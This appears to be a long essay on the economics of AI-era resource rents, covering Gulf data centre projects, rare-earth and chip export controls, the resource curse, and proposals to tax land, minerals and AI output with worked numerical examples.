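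Construction has run somewhat late. In December 2025, the head of Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund expected the first 200 megawatts (MW) in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). The two buildings were complete in December 2026 (Nagraj 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*), nineteen months after the announcement. Their 200 MW is 4% of the planned five gigawatts. Epoch AI projected that the full first gigawatt would be running around January 2028.

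Saudi Arabia's plans are even further from completion. The state-backed company Humain intends to build more than six gigawatts of data centers and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion a gigawatt, six gigawatts would cost about $246 billion, so the initial $2.5 billion would cover about 1%.

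### China's rare-earth controls

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring a licence for each export of seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets. In May, Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it could not get enough magnets.

In October China added five elements to its export controls and extended the controls to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but three weeks later the two governments settled. China paused the October measures for a year. The United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended, also for a year, a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China therefore won concessions within weeks by restricting goods that cost American buyers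 very little.

The settlement is temporary. In November 2026 China extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licences of April 2025 remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, but not its ban on sales for military use, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

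Buyers have been slow to find other suppliers. The Australian company Lynas began making dysprosium oxide in Malaysia in May 2025, but only in small amounts. In July the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in the American miner MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The deal supports a large magnet factory due to open in 2028, three years after the controls began.

An earlier case suggests that full independence takes even longer. China cut off rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands. Japan financed new mines abroad and redesigned products to use less of the materials, but after a decade or so it still depended on China for about 60% of its rare earths, down from about 90%. Prices soared and then collapsed, and the main American producer went bankrupt in 2015. Private investors have reason to fear a repeat, which is why the Defense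 Department had to guarantee a price.

China's power over rare earths comes mostly from its refineries and magnet factories, since the ores occur in many countries. Other countries could build such plants, so this power should fade in time unless China keeps prices low enough to discourage them.

### American chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese buyers got around the controls much faster than American buyers replaced rare earths, mainly because chips are small, valuable and can be used remotely.

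Smuggling was one way restricted chips reached China. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into the country between April and July 2025, and an American indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified three routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities.

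Renting was easier, since a Chinese company could use Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (plausible range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world's total. Most of China's computing comes from domestic suppliers and remote access.

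In November 2026 the United States moved to close the rental route. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), described the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the main terms:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.
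- Computing counts as significant above a threshold equal to roughly 760 H100s, added up across linked sites. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would hold over 300 times as much.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, except for American-owned buyers.

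Chinese companies expect the rule to slow their model development. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI may not release its next flagship model until 2027.

They could make up some of the loss with distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) suggests that this could undercut the chip controls. But OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, and their safeguards partly caused Z.AI's delay. Z.AI has also released a smaller model that it says performs like others three or four times its size, so better design can replace some computing power.

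China has been slow to replace the chips restricted by US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. After four years of controls, China had found partial ways around them but no substitute for the chips. It is hard to say how much power the controls have given the United States, because the share of the world's computing that China would have without them is unknown.

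### The resource curse

Countries with valuable resources have often gained less from them than expected, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner reported in 1995 that countries with large resource exports relative to their economies in 1971 grew more slowly over the next two decades. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than similar countries. One explanation is that a government funded by oil does not need to tax its citizens, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them.

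The evidence that resource wealth slows growth is weak. A resource exporter that fails to develop other industries will have large resource exports relative to its economy, so slow growth may cause the high export share rather than result from it. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte (2008) used estimates of the resources in the ground instead of exports and found no resource curse. Halvor Mehlum and colleagues (2006) found that resources slowed growth only where institutions were poor.

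The political evidence is stronger but also disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, some back to 1800, and found that they did not become less democratic as their resource income rose. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the antidemocratic effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil rents that foreign companies had kept. That seems plausible, since governments could not fund themselves with rents that went to foreign companies.

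*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies the same reasoning to AI. Companies and governments invest in people partly because people's work produces profits and taxes. If AI did the work, they would lose that reason to invest, and a government could fund itself from a few AI companies as others do from oil. Such a government could have even less reason to invest in people than an oil state does, because AI and machines might produce nearly all of the country's income. Drago and Laine therefore want technology that keeps people useful, wider access to AI, and stronger democratic institutions before full automation.

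Norway is the usual counterexample to the political resource curse, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Most of the evidence for the curse comes from countries that were not already democratic, so it is a weak guide to whether oil, or AI, would undo an established democracy. But Norway's government still needed its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Under full automation a government might not, which makes Norway's example less reassuring.

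Trammell and Patel agree that a ruler with a robot army could put down a revolt more easily. However, they consider it hopeless to keep labour essential by steering technology. They think voters could keep control even if their labour were not essential, because people can have power through their ability to cause damage as well as through their work. This is a rather uncomfortable basis for democracy, and a government with good surveillance might take that ability away.

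### Whether a weak owner keeps its rents

A state can own a resource that it cannot defend. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, largely over oil and debts. Kuwait recovered its wells and the rents from them only because stronger states, led by the United States, did not want Iraq to have them and drove it out.

Companies can lose their rents to governments without any fighting. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain", in which a government changes the terms once an investor has sunk its money. Suppose a mine would sell $300 million of copper a year and cost $100 million a year to run, and a company needs $100 million a year in profit to justify building it. Before construction, the government can ask for at most $100 million a year in tax. Once the mine exists, the company will keep running it for any profit at all, so the government can take nearly $200 million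 a year. The risk of discouraging other investors limits how much a government takes.

Governments have often taken resource rents from foreign companies. Chile nationalised its largest copper mines in 1971, and Saudi Arabia took over Aramco from four American oil companies in stages between 1973 and 1980. Both took rents from American companies and kept them, though the United States was much stronger, so a militarily weak state does not always lose control of its resources.

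Data centres would be less attractive to seize than mines. Most of a data centre's cost is computing equipment, which loses most of its value within a few years. A government that seized one would soon need new chips from the owner's home country, which might refuse to supply them.

The host country can have sunk costs too. Once it has built power stations and buildings for foreign chips, the country that supplies the chips can change the terms. Something like this happened in South-East Asia in November 2026, when the new American rule threatened the business of data centres that serve Chinese customers. The Business Times reports that Asian operators have been approaching American clients to replace the Chinese ones. The rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip has fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, though the rule may not be the only cause.

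Military pressure has already changed the Gulf's plans. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbours that host American forces. The attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops, so the alliance with the United States that brought the chips also increased the risk of attack.

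The Straits Times reports that the UAE now expects to spread most of the campus across several locations instead of one 26-square-kilometre site. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and even sites inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. The changes could be expensive, but a concentrated site is an easy target for anyone who wants to put pressure on its owner.

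Full automation could make weak resource owners less secure. An invader would not need local workers to run a captured mine, and fewer people would die if robots did the fighting. Nuclear weapons and rival powers would still deter some attacks, as they do now.

### The reinvestment race

The balance of power would also depend on how much each state reinvested. Today, investing more has a limited effect. In the standard growth model, with capital taking a third of income, a country that doubles the share of its output it invests ends up about 41% richer but then grows no faster than before, because it runs short of workers. Under full automation, the extra investment would raise its growth rate.

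If two economies start at the same size and both have a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year, one that reinvests everything will be about twice as large after two years as one that reinvests half. The ratio between them after t years is e^(0.4t), so it would reach 7.4 after five years. At Binder's rate of 0.59, which includes construction delays, the ratio would be about 1.8 after two years.

Davidson and Hadshar warn that a country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Trammell and Patel add that the country attracting the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. The gap would probably open more slowly than these claims suggest, because shifting to the right mix of industries takes years, even with very high saving. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

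A resource owner can join this race by spending its rents on machines. Suppose one state starts with all the machines and another with all the natural resources, and resources always earn 5% of output. Annual output is 0.8 times the value of the machines. If both states reinvest everything, then after t years the resource state's machines are worth e^(0.04t) − 1 times the other state's. The table shows this case and two others.

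| Who reinvests | Resource state's machines after 2 years, relative to the machine state's | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Both reinvest everything | 8% | 22% |
| Resource state everything, machine state half | 13% | 68% |
| Resource state half, machine state everything | 3% | 5% |

If both states reinvested all their income, the resource state would need about 17 years to catch up, and growth would have reached the physical limits long before then. If the other state consumed half its income, the resource state could catch up in about six years. Machine owners therefore have the advantage at first, but a resource owner that saves much more than they do could still catch up.

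The calculation assumes that the machine state is willing to sell its machines, but export controls on chips show that it might refuse. The resource state could then buy shares in foreign companies instead, but the host governments could freeze the shares, as Western governments froze around $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

The resource state could also refuse to sell. A fast-growing rival held back for a year by a cut-off would lose more than half its potential output, far more than the 5% of income that the resources earn. This threat is probably the resource state's greatest source of bargaining power early in a boom, if it can survive the rival's reaction. If it waited until sites and ores ran short, it could ask for a much larger share of income, but after five years of growth at these rates it would be bargaining with a rival whose economy was about 45 times its original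 size.

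## Taxing and sharing resource rents

A government that keeps control of its land and minerals still has to decide who gets the income from them. It can leave the rent with private owners or tax some of it. Most taxes discourage the activity being taxed, but a tax on land rent doesn't reduce the amount of land.

### Why a land tax does not shrink the supply of land

Suppose a town has 1,000 identical building plots. At a rent of $10,000 a year, tenants want exactly 1,000 plots, and each $1,000 increase in rent reduces demand by 100. The government then takes half of all land rent. If the owners tried to recover the tax by charging $12,000, tenants would want only 800 plots. The owners of the 200 empty plots would cut their price until they found tenants, bringing the rent back to $10,000. All 1,000 plots stay in use, and the government collects $5 million a year from the owners.

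Now suppose the town taxes flats instead, which builders will supply in any number for $10,000 a year each. A tax of $5,000 a year per flat raises the rent to $15,000, and at that price tenants want only 500. The government collects $2.5 million a year. The other 500 tenants go without flats that were worth, on average, $2,500 a year more to them than the flats cost to provide, a total loss of $1.25 million a year that benefits nobody.

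The tax has to vary with the rent, though. *Taxation of Economic Rents* (Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey, 2020) contrasts a tax on land value with a flat charge per unit of land. In the village example of Ricardo's theory, a 50% tax on rent would take $1,000 from plot A, $375 from B and nothing from C, and farmers would keep using all three. A flat charge of $500 per plot would make C unprofitable until the price of grain rose from $500 to about $583 a tonne.

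In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American writer Henry George proposed taxing away nearly all land rent and abolishing other taxes, a policy his followers called the single tax. He argued that the community creates the value of a site and the owner merely collects it.

The tax falls on existing landowners, not tenants. A permanent 50% tax on land rent would halve the price of land on the day the government announced it, because a buyer would receive only half of the future rent. Later buyers would lose nothing, because they would pay the lower price. Schwerhoff and colleagues call this a partial expropriation, though owners would still decide how to use the land and keep the return on anything they built.

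American data suggest that richer households own more land in absolute terms but hold a smaller fraction of their wealth in it, since most families' main asset is their home. A land tax alone would therefore take a larger fraction of wealth from the middle class than from the very rich. Paying the revenue out equally would reverse that for most people. Dividing the land itself equally is less reliable, since equal ownership created inequality in one of Song's simulations.

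### Whether rents could compensate everyone who loses

In the example of one extra machine, a tax could return to workers the $10 an hour they lost to the owners of buildings and equipment, and the $30 the machine earns would be a pure gain. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, conclude that automation could leave everybody better off. Taxing a windfall that goes to a factor in fixed supply does not reduce output.

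This depends on the factor being fixed. Land is fixed, but most of the income in the present building boom does not come from fixed factors. If the government took the whole $30 million premium on a scarce gas turbine, nobody would have a reason to build another turbine factory. A surprise tax on existing power plants would not remove any of them, but developers would expect more such taxes and build fewer new ones.

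The case for taxing mineral rents is harder to judge. Schwerhoff and colleagues review studies of oil and metal prices and conclude that the profits come mainly from market power, not scarcity, so they recommend competition policy instead of rent taxes. That advice seems too strong for a government that owns a good oil field. They also write that the best tax rate on monopoly profit, once it is identified, is 100%.

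The government must also distinguish the rent from the return on improvements. Suppose a house and its site sell for $411,000 and an appraiser values the building at $300,000, which leaves $111,000 for the land. If the appraiser overvalues the building by 10%, the estimate for the land falls by more than a quarter. Schwerhoff and colleagues think appraisers separate the two values well enough for practical purposes. Errors of that size are tolerable at a 50% tax rate, but at 95% they would be a serious problem because the tax would often take part of the return on the building.

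A cash-flow tax avoids the valuation. The government refunds a share of every investment when the company makes it and later takes the same share of the income. Suppose the rate is 78%, interest is 5%, and a company spends $100 million on a well. The government pays $78 million of that. If the well brings in $105 million a year later, the government takes $81.9 million, which is its money back with interest, so the company has in effect paid no tax. If the well brings in $150 million, the government takes $117 million. That is $35.1 million more than its money back with interest, or 78% of the $45 million above the normal return. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* points out two difficulties. The government must refund losses as readily as it taxes gains, and a high return may be a reward for risk rather than a rent.

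The weakest premise in the case for taxing and sharing rents is that one government has jurisdiction over both the winners and the losers. Land can't move, so any country can tax its own. But automation could ruin a country that exports cheap labour while the rents on land for solar farms and mines accrue elsewhere. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, acknowledge that transfers across borders are hard. They would welcome a universal basic income that covered everyone in the world, not only people born in places like Alaska. Poorer governments also collect taxes less effectively, although digital payments may make collection easier.

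### Public finance when wages shrink

About three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could raise this way. If labour's share of income is s and people's willingness to work responds to take-home pay with an elasticity ε, the maximum revenue as a share of output is

s / (1 + εs)

With ε at 0.5, a tax on wages can raise up to 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, but less than 10% when the share is 10%. All American taxes together now raise about 25% of output, which no wage tax could match if labour's share fell below about 29%.

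Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption during the period when machines do most of the work but people still do the consuming. A constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because it falls equally on spending now and later. It also taxes rents, since landowners pay it when they spend their income. In their model, a 37.5% consumption tax, the rate that would replace all American taxes, is equivalent to a 27% tax on rents from fixed factors plus a one-off 27% tax on existing wealth.

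They also expect direct taxes on fixed factors to become more useful. While capital takes only a third of income, separating its rents from its ordinary returns is hardly worth the trouble. If capital took nearly all income, a government that could separate the two would have a large base it could tax without slowing growth. Their candidates for such taxes include land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits and data sets that nobody can copy. They warn that mistakenly taxing something reproducible would reduce investment.

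Korinek and Lockwood's later stage is more speculative. In it, AI systems own the capital, reinvest most of what they produce and buy little that a consumption tax could reach. People can then share in the output only by taxing the capital itself, and the paper compares setting that tax to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree. In the simplest version, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%.

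The 4% tax applies to the whole stock of AI capital, not just to profit. If that capital grew from $100 trillion to $120 trillion in a year, the tax would be $4.8 trillion, nearly a quarter of the gain. When people are less willing to put off consumption, the best rate in this example rises to about 11%. By the same formula, it would be about 31% if the capital doubled every year. The model assumes that somebody can still make the AI systems pay the tax, which would probably be the hardest part.

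### What existing schemes have captured

Norway comes closest to the textbook method of taxing resource rents. It taxes oil profits at 78%, and most of this is a special oil tax that has worked as a cash-flow tax since 2022. The state also owns two-thirds of Equinor, the largest producer, and stakes in the fields, so it captures roughly four-fifths of the rent or more. Companies have kept investing. The money goes into a fund that held nearly 20 trillion kroner at the end of 2024, or about $310,000 per resident, and more than half of that came from investment returns. Each year the government aims to spend about 3% of the fund, or over $9,000 per resident, through the ordinary budget.

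Alaska's fund captures much less. The state constitution reserves at least a quarter of mineral royalties for it, and a typical royalty is an eighth of the oil's value, so about 3% of that value reaches the fund. If pumping the oil costs half its price, that is around 6% of the rent. The state takes more through oil taxes, which pay for its budget. The fund held more than $80 billion in 2025, and that year's dividend was $1,000 per resident. In recent years, legislators have set the dividend below what the old formula would give.

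Taxes on land alone have usually been modest. If a government charges a yearly rate t on the market price of land, it captures a fraction t/(r − g + t) of the rent, where r is the interest rate and g is the growth rate of rent. With r at 5% and g at 2%, a 1% tax captures a quarter of the rent. Danish municipalities charged 1.6% to 3.4% before a reform in 2024, which would capture 35% to 53% of the rent. The real share was lower because official valuations lagged behind the market and a cap limited yearly increases. Taiwan charges 1% to 5.5%, also on valuations well below market prices.

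Pittsburgh taxed land at more than five times the rate on buildings from about 1980 until 2001. The economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab found that the value of new building there was about 70% higher in the 1980s than in the previous two decades, while it fell in most comparable cities. They attributed most of the increase to a shortage of office space. The land tax helped mainly by letting the city avoid raising other taxes that would have discouraged building. The city dropped the system after a botched revaluation raised many homeowners' tax bills, which suggests that valuing land can be harder politically than technically.

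### Royalties on data centres and AI output

Proposals for taxing AI multiplied in 2026, and *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) lists most of them. They differ mainly in whether they tax rent or investment that can move elsewhere.

| Levy | What it falls on | Whether the payer can escape it by moving |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a town for permission to build | Mostly the value of the site | Only to a site that is nearly as good |
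| Tax on chip makers' excess profits | Monopoly profit and some reward for research | Partly, by shifting profits abroad |
| Token tax on final customers | Consumption | No, if it applies wherever the computing happens |
| Tax on all computing or on data-centre electricity | Machines and buildings | Yes |
| Slower tax deductions for data centres | New investment | Yes |
| One-off tax paid in company shares | Existing wealth, including expected rents | Hard for existing firms, easier for new ones |

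The first row covers President Trump's October 2026 call for data center operators to make deals with the towns that host them. He told operators to pay the community, its residents or both, according to The News International's *Trump calls for data center dividend for local communities* (2026). This is close to a royalty on permission to build. If a site lets a developer open a one-gigawatt campus a year early, and that is worth $2 billion, the town could charge $1 billion and still get the campus, but at $3 billion the developer would go elsewhere.

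A tax on AI output differs from a tax on resource rents, though its supporters often use the same language. *Death to data centers?* (Dell 2026) proposes taxing tokens (the units of text that AI models process) or computing, as AI's version of the severance taxes that states charge on oil. Dell runs an energy investment firm and so has an interest in data centres being built. American governments collect $40 billion to $45 billion a year from oil and gas, or about $125 per American. Dell also mentions an idea from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI companies might hand over 3% of model revenue. At the recent revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, that would be about $3.5 billion, or $10 per American.

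The comparison with oil is weak, because an oil company has to drill where the oil is, while a data centre in another country can produce the same tokens. A tax on customers would apply wherever the tokens were produced. Korinek and Lockwood support token taxes on final consumers but would exempt business use, because taxing it would make production less efficient. While running for governor of California, Tom Steyer proposed a version that would charge large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data to finance a public fund, but the proposal doesn't specify a rate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

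US Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner want to stop companies that control AI data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment in the first year. Gordon and Patel report in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that Wyden would also add an excise tax to help affected workers and communities. Tax Foundation analysts object that the proposed deduction rules would push data centres abroad and that taxing profits would work better, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*.

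They have a point, because a cash-flow tax combines an immediate deduction for investment with no deduction for interest. American companies can often deduct both, which can turn the tax on a debt-financed data centre into a subsidy. Ending the interest deduction while keeping the immediate deduction for investment would move the corporate tax towards rent and away from investment.

Senator Bernie Sanders would have the government take half the shares of the largest AI companies, a stake worth an estimated $7 trillion according to LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*. That is about $20,000 per American, and a 3% yearly payout would give each person about $600 a year. The companies' value already exists, so a single surprise levy would not reduce past investment, but investors in the next company would worry about a second one. Korinek and Lockwood prefer that governments build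 up stakes early, partly as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares will be worth little, but the government could still tax wages.

### What a 50% tax could pay each person

The world produces about $115 trillion a year, or $14,000 for each of its 8.2 billion people. Natural resources other than city land earn about 3% of this. City land is harder to measure, but Schwerhoff and colleagues cite an estimate that it makes up 13% of world wealth, with farmland another 16%. If land earned the same return as other wealth, and all wealth earned a third of income, city land would add about 4 percentage points. Counting farmland the same way would bring the total to around 10%, so 3% and 10% are reasonable lower and upper figures.

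The table shows the result of taxing these rents at 50% and sharing the money equally among everyone in the world. The last three rows start from the 10% figure, with output ten times as large and the same population.

| Case | Share of rents in income | Rent per person | Yearly payment from a 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, without city land | 3% | $420 | $210 |
| Today, with city land | 10% | $1,400 | $700 |
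| Output grows tenfold, share falls | 3% | $4,200 | $2,100 |
| Output grows tenfold, share holds | 10% | $14,000 | $7,000 |
| Output grows tenfold, share rises | 30% | $42,000 | $21,000 |

Under the CES formula, land's share falls to 3% if the elasticity of substitution is 2 and rises to 30% if it is about two-thirds. Even if the share falls to 3%, the payment to landowners triples, because output grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks.

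The payments are an upper bound on new money, because governments in Norway, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere already take much of their oil rent. Nobody has a way to collect such a tax worldwide. Today's $700 payment would be large in the poorest countries, where average income is below $1,000, but small in the United States.

Wages now provide a little over half of world income, roughly $7,000 per person a year. If rents stayed at 10% of income, a 50% tax on them would pay people about that much on average once the economy had grown tenfold. If the share fell to 3%, as it might if Trammell and Patel are right about machines, the tax would replace less than a third of today's wages, and the rest would have to come from taxing consumption or the owners of machines. Korinek and Stiglitz's compensation would also arrive late. Tenfold growth takes nearly nine years at 30% a year, and if wages collapsed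 at the start, the first payments would be closer to $700.
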